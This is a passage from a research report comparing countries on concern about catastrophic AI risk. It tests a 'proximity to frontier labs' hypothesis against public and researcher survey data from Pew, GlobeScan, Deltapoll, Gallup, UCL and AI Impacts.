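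To separate the effects of proximity and economic priorities, researchers need countries where distance from the frontier and efforts to catch up don't go together. Finland has no frontier laboratory and is not trying to build a rival to OpenAI. Under the economic explanation, its government is therefore free to worry, but it should be relatively unconcerned if proximity matters more. China hosts frontier laboratories and is also trying to overtake the United States, so proximity predicts high concern and economic priorities predict low concern.

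The experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg gives an initial indication of public priorities. People in Britain, Germany and the United States strongly preferred regulation that put safety ahead of innovation. The preference was modest in India, and in China it was too small to be statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people in India and China may place more value on growth driven by technology, partly because their countries are at an earlier stage of economic development. Proximity to frontier laboratories doesn't explain this pattern well, because China hosts them and India doesn't, while Germany has none but its results were close to those of Britain and the United States. Chinese respondents' support for regulating AI at all was still among the highest of the seven countries, which suggests they were not relaxed about it.

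A country in the lead can also put growth first. The United States has emphasised innovation over safety in recent years, and its government might say that it must not let itself be overtaken. The economic explanation could cover any country that is racing, whether ahead or behind, but it would then predict low official concern almost everywhere. The Nordic states would be among the few countries whose levels of concern could refute it. The narrower version, covering only governments that are trying to catch up, is more useful because it predicts which countries should differ.

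This explanation is also mainly about governments, so it allows for disagreement between the public and its leaders. In Japan, about 70% of people wanted stricter regulation of AI development in a 2023 poll cited by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, while the government was promoting AI as fast as it could. If proximity to frontier labs drove concern, both should have shown little of it. The poll is not conclusive, though, because people may have wanted regulation for reasons other than catastrophic risk. The foundation lists privacy, copyright and unreliable answers among common Japanese complaints about AI.

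### Networks and language

Worry about AI catastrophe is older than most of the laboratories. According to the networks explanation, officials in London and Washington are concerned because they live near the universities, funders and safety organisations that took up the subject, and the same conditions explain why their countries host laboratories.

Leicht, who criticises the AI safety movement's strategy, describes such a network, with major funders, mentoring programmes for newcomers, and branches in many countries that lobby their own governments. According to Leicht, the programmes lead many capable people who want to help their home countries to work on American policy or on regulating American laboratories instead. A network can therefore spread concern abroad while drawing the most concerned people away. Leicht gives no figures by country, but Koskinen's account of researchers who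 left the field in Japan for lack of funding is consistent with this.

The best comparative evidence on language is an August 2025 YouGov poll of nine Western countries. People in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States were more negative about AI than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. In the English-speaking countries, 25–28% thought the benefits of AI would outweigh the drawbacks, compared with 42% of Danes and 49% of Spaniards. Another 31–36% expected the drawbacks to outweigh the benefits, compared with 14–27% in the other five countries. People in the English-speaking countries were also more worried about their future careers (33–36%, compared with 21–28%), and the gap was larger among adults under 30.

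These results count against proximity as an explanation of general attitudes to AI. Canada and Australia have no frontier laboratory, yet their people were about as pessimistic as Americans and Britons about whether AI will do more good than harm. Of the other five countries, France has the strongest claim to be a host, because of Mistral, and its people were among the more positive.

YouGov's poll supports a link between language and general negativity about AI, but not between language and fear of extinction. When YouGov asked people to choose the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, only 9–16% in each country included robots or AI, while 53–65% included nuclear war. It reported no gap between English-speaking and other countries on this question, which comes closer to measuring the salience of catastrophic risk than a question about benefits and drawbacks. People in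 English-speaking countries may be more negative about AI because of worries about work, where YouGov found some of its clearest differences.

It is also unclear which feature of English-speaking countries matters. If it were only the ability to read American and British news, Danes, who mostly speak good English, should be gloomier than they are. The four countries also share television, social media and political arguments, and have similar labour markets. Any of these could make attitudes in Toronto and Sydney resemble those in London, even if safety organisations had no influence.

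Comparisons within Canada could help separate these influences. Bengio works at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, which is mostly French-speaking and has no frontier laboratory. If concern spreads through professional networks, Montreal's AI researchers should be among the most worried anywhere. If it spreads through English-language media, French-speaking Quebeckers should be less worried than people in Ontario. Proximity to a frontier laboratory would predict neither difference. In Japan or South Korea, a survey could compare people who follow the news in English with otherwise similar people who don't, although those who seek out foreign news may already be more interested in AI.

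The network and proximity explanations overlap most in the movement of people, because laboratories and safety charities hire from the same small group. Timing should help to distinguish the two explanations. If a foundation opened a well-funded safety institute in a city without a laboratory, and local officials became more concerned over the following years, that would favour networks. If officials became concerned only after a frontier developer arrived, that would favour proximity. China also offers a useful test, because its laboratories are close to the frontier but most of its public debate takes place in Chinese, outside the English-speaking network.

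### Culture

Half of the reasons that Yamakawa gave for Japanese passivity about existential risk were cultural, and similar explanations have circulated for years. *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* (Ito, 2018) attributes Western wariness to religion and to the West's history of industrial-scale slavery. Presumably, people who inherited stories of masters and slaves find it easier to imagine a machine rising against its owner. The essay also mentions that the Japanese city of Niiza registered Astro Boy, a robot hero from comics and television, as a resident.

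Some cultural explanations are about particular countries. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, start from the idea that religious traditions that attribute spirit to objects may make Japanese people readier to treat AI as humanlike. Western traditions often draw a stricter line between people and machines. Claims about China usually concern collectivism. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), which compares German and Chinese attitudes, reports the view that people in collectivist cultures like China may be more trusting and optimistic about AI.

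The cultural explanation, unlike the others, can explain why two people react differently to the same warning about an AI that escapes human control. One may find it plausible while the other finds it faintly ridiculous. If upbringing affects that reaction, more information and more safety organisations would have less effect in Tokyo than in London.

Direct tests have given it mixed support. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* reports two experiments with 669 Japanese and Dutch participants. On a questionnaire, the Japanese participants were more positive about robots than the Dutch. But an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how strongly people link two ideas, showed no such difference, and both groups moderately preferred humans. The two groups may therefore differ more in the opinions they express than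 in their automatic reactions. Liking robots is also weak evidence of whether someone expects a more powerful system to stay under control.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' own results don't fit the claim about spirits in objects. They had 1,100 people in ten countries talk to a chatbot for about four minutes and then rate how humanlike it was on a scale of one to five. Japan and South Korea were grouped with the United States and Germany, and this group's average was 3.29. India was grouped with Indonesia, Egypt, Nigeria, Brazil and Mexico, whose average was 3.98. So the Japanese were not unusually ready to see the chatbot as a person, and the Indians were more like the Brazilians than the Japanese. With only about 100 people per country, the position of any single country is uncertain.

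Surveys of broader values also do not show a single Asian culture. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) grouped 24 countries and territories by their values, leaving out attitudes to AI, using provisional World Values Survey data on 40,960 people. Japan, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand were in a group with the United States, Canada and Sweden. Indonesia and Bangladesh were in another with Egypt and Morocco, and Malaysia and Pakistan were in a third with Nigeria and Peru. The survey also asked whether AI was good or bad for humanity. Sorting individuals into eleven types by their values accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in their answers. General optimism about science and technology was a much better predictor. The data did not include China, India, South Korea or Britain, so they can't show how those countries compare with Japan.

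The four Asian countries most relevant here also differ in their attitudes to AI. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* describes an earlier eight-country survey that found mostly excitement in India and an emphasis on usefulness in South Korea. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation finds Japanese opinion strikingly pessimistic, similar to that of several Western countries and far from the optimism of China. Some of this may reflect the Japanese tendency to agree with few survey statements of any kind, but the finding gives little sign that Japanese people are at ease with machines. The foundation attributes the pessimism to a bleak economic outlook, low trust in government and business, and little experience of AI, and does not mention religion or robots. In one comparison, about 19% of Japanese employees used AI at work, against 30–55% in the other countries.

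The cultural explanation would explain very little if it gave each country a separate cultural cause, because it could then fit any ranking of countries after the fact. It could, for example, attribute Japan's calm to religious traditions, China's to collectivism and India's to something else. A single account of "Asian" attitudes is at least testable, but the evidence for it is weak.

Culture changes slowly and travels with people, which suggests two tests. If concern in a country rises sharply within a year or two, culture can't be the main cause of the rise, though it might still affect how concerned people were to begin with. Researchers could also compare Japanese and Chinese staff at laboratories in San Francisco with their American colleagues and with similar specialists at home. If proximity explains concern, the emigrants should worry about as much as their colleagues, whereas if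 culture explains it, they should be closer to the specialists at home. The comparison would have to account for the possibility that people who move to California to build AI were unusual before they left.

### Predictions for eight countries

The table below shows how much concern each explanation predicts in a country, relative to the other seven. Proximity means hosting a frontier laboratory, so Canada's border with the United States does not count. The economic column applies only to governments and uses the narrower version of that explanation, which predicts lower concern where a government is trying to catch up. The culture column uses the contrast between Asia and the West, which has weaknesses but is the only version of the cultural explanation that yields predictions in advance.

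Some of the entries are rough judgements. Britain is in the middle for dependence because DeepMind has staff there but a foreign owner. Britain and Canada are in the middle for economic priorities because both want a larger AI industry but neither is attempting a state-led frontier project like South Korea's. India and Finland are in the middle for networks because many of their officials and researchers work in English but at some distance from the main funders and safety organisations.

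The usual comparison of the United States with Japan and South Korea is of little use because it can separate dependence from the other explanations but can't distinguish among the others. China is the most informative case for the proximity hypothesis because only that hypothesis predicts high concern there. Canada and Finland test it from the other direction. Neither hosts a frontier laboratory, so high concern in either would need another explanation.

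| Country | Proximity | Dependence | Economic priorities | Networks and language | Culture | Explanations that predict the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High | Low | High | High | High | All except dependence |
| Britain | High | Middle | Middle | High | High | Proximity, networks and culture (high); dependence and economic priorities (middle) |
| China | High | Low | Low | Low | Low | All except proximity |
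| Japan | Low | High | Low | Low | Low | All except dependence |
| South Korea | Low | High | Low | Low | Low | All except dependence |
| India | Low | High | Low | Middle | Low | Proximity, economic priorities and culture (low) |
| Canada | Low | High | Middle | High | High | Dependence, networks and culture (high) |
| Finland | Low | High | High | Middle | High | Dependence, economic priorities and culture (high) |

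## Is the public more worried in host countries?

Americans are among the most worried in almost every international survey about AI, as the proximity hypothesis predicts. But Canadians and Australians are about as worried, though their countries host no frontier laboratory, and in a 2025 survey that covered all six main countries, young people in China were among the least worried. Most of these surveys also measure only worry about AI in general, not about catastrophe.

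### Questions about extinction and loss of control

The most direct survey question about catastrophe dates from October 2023, when the British government was preparing for the Bletchley summit. For the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, Deltapoll interviewed about 1,100 adults online in each of nine countries: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Respondents said whether they agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction" from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The wording follows the statement that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed that May.

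Agreement was highest in South Korea, at 56%, and lowest in Germany, at 40%. Both host countries, the United States and Britain, were below South Korea, which had no frontier laboratory. With samples of this size, chance can move each figure by about three percentage points, much less than the gap between South Korea and Germany.

No more than 13% disagreed in any country, so at least 47% of Germans and 31% of South Koreans took neither side. Many of them had probably never thought about the question. The statement is also easy to accept, because agreeing requires no money or sacrifice. It measures agreement rather than salience, and the hypothesis predicts a clearer difference in salience.

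South Koreans were the most willing to make preventing extinction from AI a priority, but they were also fairly positive about AI overall. When Deltapoll asked whether AI had more risks or more benefits, the largest group in South Korea, Italy and Singapore chose benefits, while the largest group in the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Japan chose risks. Surveys that ask only about AI in general may therefore be a poor guide to how seriously a country's people take the worst outcomes.

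Deltapoll also asked about three specific dangers: AI-assisted cyberattacks, AI that helps design biological weapons, and humans losing control of AI. In nearly all nine countries, more than half of respondents were worried about these. Support for outside testing of powerful AI ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore. Support for a government-backed safety institute ranged from 51% in Japan to 65% in Italy, with 62% in Britain, which was about to set one up. When countries are ranked by support for either measure, hosts and non-hosts are mixed together.

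The survey is three years old, and it left out China and India. Deltapoll put the question about risks and benefits to British adults more recently, in June 2026, and 52% saw more risks than benefits, up from 48% in October 2023, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*. That rise is barely larger than sampling error, although AI models became far more capable in those years.

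A 2026 survey by the British research firm Public First came closer to measuring salience, because it asked people which problems concerned them most. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries put AI development among their main concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration or energy security. Loss of human control, job losses and misuse were among the most common fears, and many respondents described futures in which AI "takes control". The idea of uncontrollable AI has therefore spread well beyond the countries that build it, although people may imagine very different things, from the plot of a film to a failure of office software.

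The same survey asked whether AI would make society better or worse. Americans and Canadians were the most negative, followed by the French, the British and the Germans. The Japanese were less negative than these five. Nigerians were the most positive, followed by the Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians. The ranking only partly fits the proximity hypothesis, because Canada, France and Germany ranked close to the two host countries, the United States and Britain. The survey did not include China or South Korea.

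### AI as a serious global problem

GlobeScan, a polling firm, ran the most useful survey for comparing the six main countries. In July and August 2025, it surveyed 31,960 people online in 33 markets, including China. Respondents rated a list of global problems, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence", on a four-point scale from very serious to not at all serious.

The country figures in GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* are for Generation Z, the youngest adults in the survey. The United States and India were highest, with 40% in each calling the dangers very serious. Britain and Singapore were both at 30%, Canada at 27%, South Korea at 21% and China at 13%. Japan and Thailand were lowest at 12%.

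The question measures worry more directly than asking whether people like AI, but "dangers" could mean almost anything. GlobeScan discusses the results mostly in terms of jobs and career prospects, an obvious worry for people who have just started work. Young Americans and young Indians may well have given the same answer for different reasons, with neither group thinking of human extinction.

Sampling error is also larger than the size of the whole survey suggests. The survey averaged about 970 people per market, and only some of them belong to Generation Z. If a quarter did, each country's figure would be based on about 240 people and could be off by six points in either direction. An error that size is much too small to explain the gap between the United States and China, but it makes the order of countries in the middle of the list unreliable.

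GlobeScan's *Putting AI Concerns in Perspective* (2023) reports that an average of 26% of adults of all ages across 31 countries and territories called AI's dangers very serious, compared with 64% for climate change.

### Surveys about AI in general

The American organisation Pew Research Center asks a vaguer question than GlobeScan, but asks it of all adults. In 2025 it asked people in 25 countries whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April, and 5,023 Americans answered this question in June (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*).

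The results in Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025) only partly fit the proximity hypothesis. The share of people more concerned than excited about AI was higher in the two hosts, the United States (50%) and Britain (39%), than in three non-hosts, Japan (28%), India (19%) and South Korea (16%). But Italy tied with the United States at 50%, and Australia (49%), Brazil (48%), Greece (47%) and Canada (45%) were all above Britain. China was not in the survey.

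The table below compares these answers with GlobeScan's.

| Country | Hosts a frontier laboratory | Generation Z calling AI's dangers very serious, 2025 | Adults more concerned than excited about AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | 40% | 50% |
| Britain | Disputed | 30% | 39% |
| China | Yes | 13% | Not asked |
| India | No | 40% | 19% |
| South Korea | No | 21% | 16% |
| Japan | No | 12% | 28% |
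| Singapore | No | 30% | Not asked |
| Canada | No | 27% | 45% |
| Australia | No | 34% | 49% |
| Germany | No | 24% | 29% |
| Sweden | No | 18% | 31% |
| Italy | No | 13% | 50% |

In Pew's survey, the shares of adults who had heard or read a lot about AI were lower in the two host countries, the United States (47%) and Britain (41%), than in Japan, France and Germany. This counts against the idea that laboratories worry people by keeping AI in the local news. Japan had the highest share of any country surveyed, at 53%. The share closely followed national income, with a correlation of 0.81. Ignorance of AI therefore doesn't explain Japan's low level of concern, though Japanese news may cover AI products more than warnings about them.

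Trust in government may explain some of the differences. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are more enthusiastic about AI are generally more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. In India, 89% trusted their country to do so, the highest share in the survey, which may be one reason so few Indians were mainly concerned. High trust can't be the reason in Japan, where the share was only 41%, slightly below the 44% in the United States.

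In September 2026 Pew published a survey of 37 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that awareness of AI is growing, that concern is growing in some places, and that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that a median of 37% of adults across the countries were mainly concerned. Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. A year earlier, this had also been true of South Korea.

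South Koreans were also, along with Australians, the most likely in the new survey to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years (76%, against 71% of Americans). A country's rank can therefore vary greatly depending on which worry a pollster asks about. The Pew Research Center has asked the broader question for longer in the United States, where 52% of adults were more concerned than excited in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. American concern therefore rose while the country remained at the frontier. The rise could be a response to more capable models, but also to layoffs, deepfakes or other effects of AI.

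Gallup and Microsoft have begun an even larger study, which will eventually cover 140 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports results from the first 37. Positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of them (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The three exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

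Gault observes that Americans live where companies build and first release much of the world's AI, and that company insiders have told them repeatedly in recent months that it could end all life on Earth. This is roughly the publicity mechanism, and it would explain worry in the United States but not in Egypt or Palestine. A Gallup scientist suggested that people who already live with a lot of stress may carry it into their answers about AI. The same scientist listed Britain, the Netherlands, Canada, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta among the countries near the top for worry, though only one of those six has any claim to a frontier laboratory. Gallup calls the pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West", though it did not yet have results for France or Germany.

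Exposure to AI may not always raise concern. In Gallup's data, frequent users tend to trust AI more and worry less, although the survey can't show whether use reassures people or relaxed people use AI more. If use does reassure people, it could counteract anxiety caused by news about AI. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, found that people in advanced economies reported less AI training and literacy than people in emerging ones. That could contribute to the pessimism in rich countries, whether or not they host a laboratory.

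Stanford University reproduces results from a yearly survey by the polling company Ipsos, which asks people whether they agree with statements about being nervous or excited about AI. People in Japan agree with few of the statements, and people in India have become more nervous. The survey is one of the few large ones with Chinese data, although Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that Ipsos supplied the 2025 figures for China separately and may not have published them. Across the surveyed countries, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025.

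National characteristics can also explain only some of the differences in worry between people. The International Social Survey Programme, a long-running collaboration between research institutes, asked people in 29 countries in 2024 about job losses to AI, driverless cars and operations by robots. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, calculate that differences between countries accounted for only 5–7% of the variation in the answers. The rest was between people in the same country. If fear of catastrophe varies in a similar way, hosting a laboratory could explain only a small part of who worries, even if it explained every difference between countries. Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable than most countries with driverless cars and robot surgeons, which fits the cultural explanation better than most results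 do. But the Philippines was the most worried country on all three questions, so the comfort is not a general Asian trait.

### A test with six countries

GlobeScan's figures cover all six main countries on the same question, so they allow a simple test of the proximity hypothesis. The host countries, the United States (40%), Britain (30%) and China (13%), average 27.7%. The non-hosts, India (40%), South Korea (21%) and Japan (12%), average 24.3%, which is 3.3 points lower.

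If hosting had no effect on concern, any three of the six countries could have been the hosts without changing the figures. There are 20 ways to choose three countries from six, and in 8 of them the chosen three lead the others by at least as much as the real hosts do. For example, India, Britain and South Korea would lead by 8.7 points. A lead at least as large as the real one would therefore occur 40% of the time by chance, so it is no evidence that hosting affects concern.

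A comparison of six countries could not have provided strong evidence on its own. Even if the three hosts had taken the top three places, the probability of that happening by chance would have been 5%, because there are 20 ways to choose three countries from six. Social scientists often use 5% as the threshold for taking a pattern seriously, so a perfect result would only just have reached it. A comparison this small would almost certainly miss a small true effect.

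The result also depends heavily on China. Without it, the two remaining hosts average 35% and their lead grows to 10.7 points. But three of the ten possible pairs from the remaining five countries have a lead at least that large, because India has the same figure as the United States. A pair chosen at random would therefore match or beat the hosts' lead 30% of the time, and with only five countries that probability could not be lower than 10%. If Britain is instead counted as a non-host, the lead almost disappears, with the United States and China averaging 26.5% against 25.8% for the other four.

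Adding more countries makes the test stronger but gives the hypothesis little support. Across GlobeScan's 33 markets, the three hosts average 27.7% and the other thirty average 25.3%. About a third of all possible groups of three markets have an average at least as high as the hosts'. These figures are for young people, so a survey of all adults could give a different result.

The same test on Pew's data is more favourable to the hypothesis. Among the five main countries in its survey, the United States and Britain hold the top two places, which would happen by chance one time in ten. Among all 25 countries, 21 of the 300 possible pairs, or 7%, have an average at least as high as theirs. This is suggestive, but Pew's data leave out China, the host that counted most against the hypothesis in GlobeScan's survey.

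This kind of test also treats countries as independent, but the United States and Britain share a language and much of their media. The fairest comparison is with other rich English-speaking countries. In Pew's survey, Australia and Canada averaged 47% mainly concerned, compared with 44.5% for the United States and Britain. English-speaking countries are more worried, but having a frontier laboratory does not seem to add to their worry. This comparison covers only four countries, but it is the least likely to be distorted by confounders such as language or wealth.

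### Why the answers are hard to compare

India and Italy show how much a ranking can depend on the survey. India tied for first in GlobeScan's list but was second from the bottom in Pew's, while Italy tied for first in Pew's and was close to the bottom in GlobeScan's. Opinion can't have changed that much within months. The two surveys used different questions and sampled different people, and in some countries those differences affect the ranking more than proximity to AI laboratories does.

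In India, the main problem is probably who answers the surveys. Pew's interviewers visited people in person, and 35% said they had heard nothing about AI, while another 19% gave no answer. An online survey like GlobeScan's misses most of these people and reaches those who are more urban, educated and connected. It may be a good guide to what young Indian professionals think, but it is a poor guide to the views of the whole country. Even in Pew's survey, 26% of Indians did not answer the question about concern and excitement. Excluding them raises the share who were mainly concerned from 19% to about 26%, still slightly below Japan's share.

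In 18 of Pew's 25 countries, older adults were more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned about AI, so GlobeScan's figures for Generation Z don't represent the whole population. The generation gap also varies by country. In South Korea, 52% of adults under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. In the United States, the figures were 60% and 38%. Young South Koreans are therefore a particularly poor guide to what older South Koreans think.

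Pew's survey method may also have raised the American figure. Pew interviewed people by telephone in Britain, Japan and South Korea and face to face in India, but most Americans answered online. People may admit to worry more readily online than to an interviewer. Australia was the only other country where Pew used a mostly online panel, and its level of concern was also near the top. But Italians answered by telephone and were as concerned as Americans, so the method can't explain the whole pattern.

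Countries are also hard to compare because people differ in how often they avoid strong answers or choose the middle option, a problem especially in East Asia. GlobeScan's figures count only people who chose "very serious", the most extreme answer, so they will understate concern wherever people avoid extremes. Pew's question has a middle option, which 61% of South Koreans and 55% of Japanese chose, compared with 38% of Americans.

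Looking only at people who took a side reduces the effect of a preference for the middle option. Among them, 83% of Americans were more concerned than excited, followed by 75% of Britons, 64% of Japanese, 54% of Indians and 42% of South Koreans. The two hosts and three non-hosts are in the same order as before, so that preference doesn't explain the order. Canada, however, is level with the United States at 83%. Deltapoll's survey is another hint that Japanese concern is easy to underestimate. Japan had the lowest support for testing AI and for a safety institute, but people could express support for these only by agreeing. When the question was a choice between more risks and more benefits, Japanese respondents took the same side as Americans and Britons.

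A better remedy is to compare AI with other dangers within each country. GlobeScan's format would allow this because the same people rate many problems on the same scale. Among young Japanese, 12% for AI might be fairly high if they call few problems very serious, but it would be low if 60% of them call climate change very serious. The comparison needs each country's answers on every problem.

Translation can change the meaning or strength of a survey question. "Concerned" in English may mean anything from slightly uneasy to seriously worried. Japanese has *shinpai*, an everyday word for worry, and *kenen*, a more formal word common in news and official documents, and a translator has to pick one. The phrase "mitigating the risk of extinction" is even harder to translate because it is stiff even in English. Pollsters often have a second translator turn the question back into the original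 language to catch mistakes, but this catches wrong meanings better than differences in strength.

Small changes in wording can affect answers even within one language. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, found that American answers about the risk of extinction by 2100 depend strongly on how pollsters frame the question. Most Americans agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority, yet they are more concerned about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, and fewer than 1% name AI as their top political concern. If the wording of a question can change the answers this much within one country, comparing answers to differently worded questions across countries is close to useless.

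Most of the available survey questions about extinction cannot show whether people in host countries worry more. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of 1,785 survey questions from 50 countries, has only 21 in its three groups on extinction or catastrophic risk. One group covers a single country, another covers two, and the third has 13 questions from ten countries. A similar group on superintelligence and loss of control has 12 questions, while 161 questions from 37 countries are about how people feel about AI in general. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review by a research centre on AI governance, draws mainly on North America and Europe, especially the United States and Britain, and warns against applying its findings elsewhere. YouGov asked about the most likely causes of extinction only in Western countries.

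The shortage of survey data matters most in China and India, the two countries where better data could change the conclusion. A survey asking adults in all six countries the same questions about loss of control of AI, its misuse to cause mass casualties, pandemics and nuclear war would be fairly cheap compared with studies that Pew and Gallup already run. In India, it would need face-to-face interviews. In China, pollsters would also have to consider how freely people answer questions about a technology that their government promotes.

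## Are researchers and laboratory staff more worried the closer they work to the frontier?

Six countries are too few to test the proximity hypothesis well, but it also predicts that, among the thousands of people who work on AI, those closest to the frontier worry most. The large surveys find almost no difference in concern between university and company researchers. Interviews and a staff statement suggest that people at frontier laboratories are more concerned than most academics, but people who already worry about AI may be more likely to work there.

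### What researchers name as their main worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London, is probably the largest survey of AI researchers. The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to an online repository since 2020, and in June 2024 emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. Fewer than 8% responded, and the team analysed answers from 4,260 people. Of these respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and the rest in companies or government. The survey was available only in English.

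The team asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 answers by hand, assigning each up to three categories. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, such as human extinction or a rogue AI taking over. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%) were all more common.

The 3.4% probably understates concern about catastrophic risk. Another 4.0% mentioned keeping AI under control or in line with human values, and some of those who mentioned malicious use may have been thinking of engineered viruses. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents said what kind of misuse they meant. Respondents could also name only one worry, so the question measured which worry was most prominent in their minds.

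According to Karanam, the share naming existential risk was about the same in academia and industry. Researchers in companies were also more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Neither result fits the proximity hypothesis. But most companies that employ AI researchers are far from the frontier, so working in industry is a poor measure of how close someone works to it. Strong concern at four or five laboratories could easily be hidden in the industry average.

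Researchers' concern about catastrophic risk varied more with their expectations about AI than with their employer. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey left undefined, is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Working at a frontier laboratory could therefore raise people's concern if it convinces them that AGI is coming.

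O'Donovan and colleagues favour a different theory, held by some sociologists, that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than people one step removed, who see the results but not the problems behind them. They see support for this in the wide range of worries that researchers named. This is weak evidence, because variety across the whole field doesn't show that the researchers nearest the frontier are the least certain. Researchers were clearly more positive than the public, though. 9% thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of people in an official British survey from 2023.

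The paper does not report worries by country. Of the researchers who said where they worked, a quarter were in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China. The team did compare those in Britain with the rest, and found no substantial difference on any major issue.

### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

Researchers sound more worried when asked for a probability. In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, 15% of those it contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median probability of 5% that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more. The median was 5% in both academia and industry, so this survey also gives no sign that company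 researchers are more worried. The survey is now three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

The two surveys don't contradict each other. A researcher can believe that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity and still name misinformation as the main worry, perhaps because it is already happening. But because the surveys used different formats, we can't compare UCL's 3.4% with AI Impacts' 5% to tell which group was more concerned. O'Donovan and colleagues also object to asking for probabilities, because it assumes AI researchers can forecast. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

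AI Impacts accepts that its respondents have no special skill at forecasting, and their answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction was 5%, but it rose to 10% when the question was about extinction caused by humans' inability to control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI overall. In a related study of college graduates, estimates of the risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question included the odds of some rare events as examples. Comparisons between laboratory staff and academics, like those between countries, therefore need identical questions.

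A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophe within five years at 21.5% on average, and the chance for weapons and cyberattacks that use AI at 21.0%. With "pragmatic" safeguards, both estimates fell to about 12%.

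These figures look far more alarming than those from AI Impacts, but a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, both far less severe than extinction. The panel was also unusual because members needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance, and some of them volunteered. Saeri and colleagues warn that volunteers may be more worried than other experts.

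The Delphi study can't test whether people who work closer to the frontier worry more, because only nine participants worked at frontier AI companies. The main results combine the whole panel, and experts rated only the risks they knew about. Even if Saeri and colleagues' public data allow a breakdown by employer, an average for nine people would depend heavily on which nine had agreed to take part.

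### Inside the frontier laboratories

A small interview study comes closest to comparing frontier staff with academics. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. They were asked about AI that does AI research, which could lead to an "intelligence explosion" in which each generation of AI builds a better one, faster than the last. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and those who saw little danger were largely academics.

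Everyone at a frontier company said that colleagues discussed the possibility regularly, and some said that their leaders encouraged these discussions. Academics had often given it little thought. One doctoral student said that raising it at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some academics may therefore be more worried than they say, which may explain part of the gap between the two groups.

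The interviews give some support to the information mechanism, the idea that people worry because they see new capabilities early. A former frontier researcher said that staff had watched several years of progress from the inside and seen repeated predictions of a slowdown prove wrong. But participants from the laboratories also said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for jobs there, and sceptics thought that companies exaggerate to please investors. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to an interview. Ten of the 25 came through personal recommendations or contacts from a training programme in AI safety, so the group probably leaned towards people who take the subject seriously.

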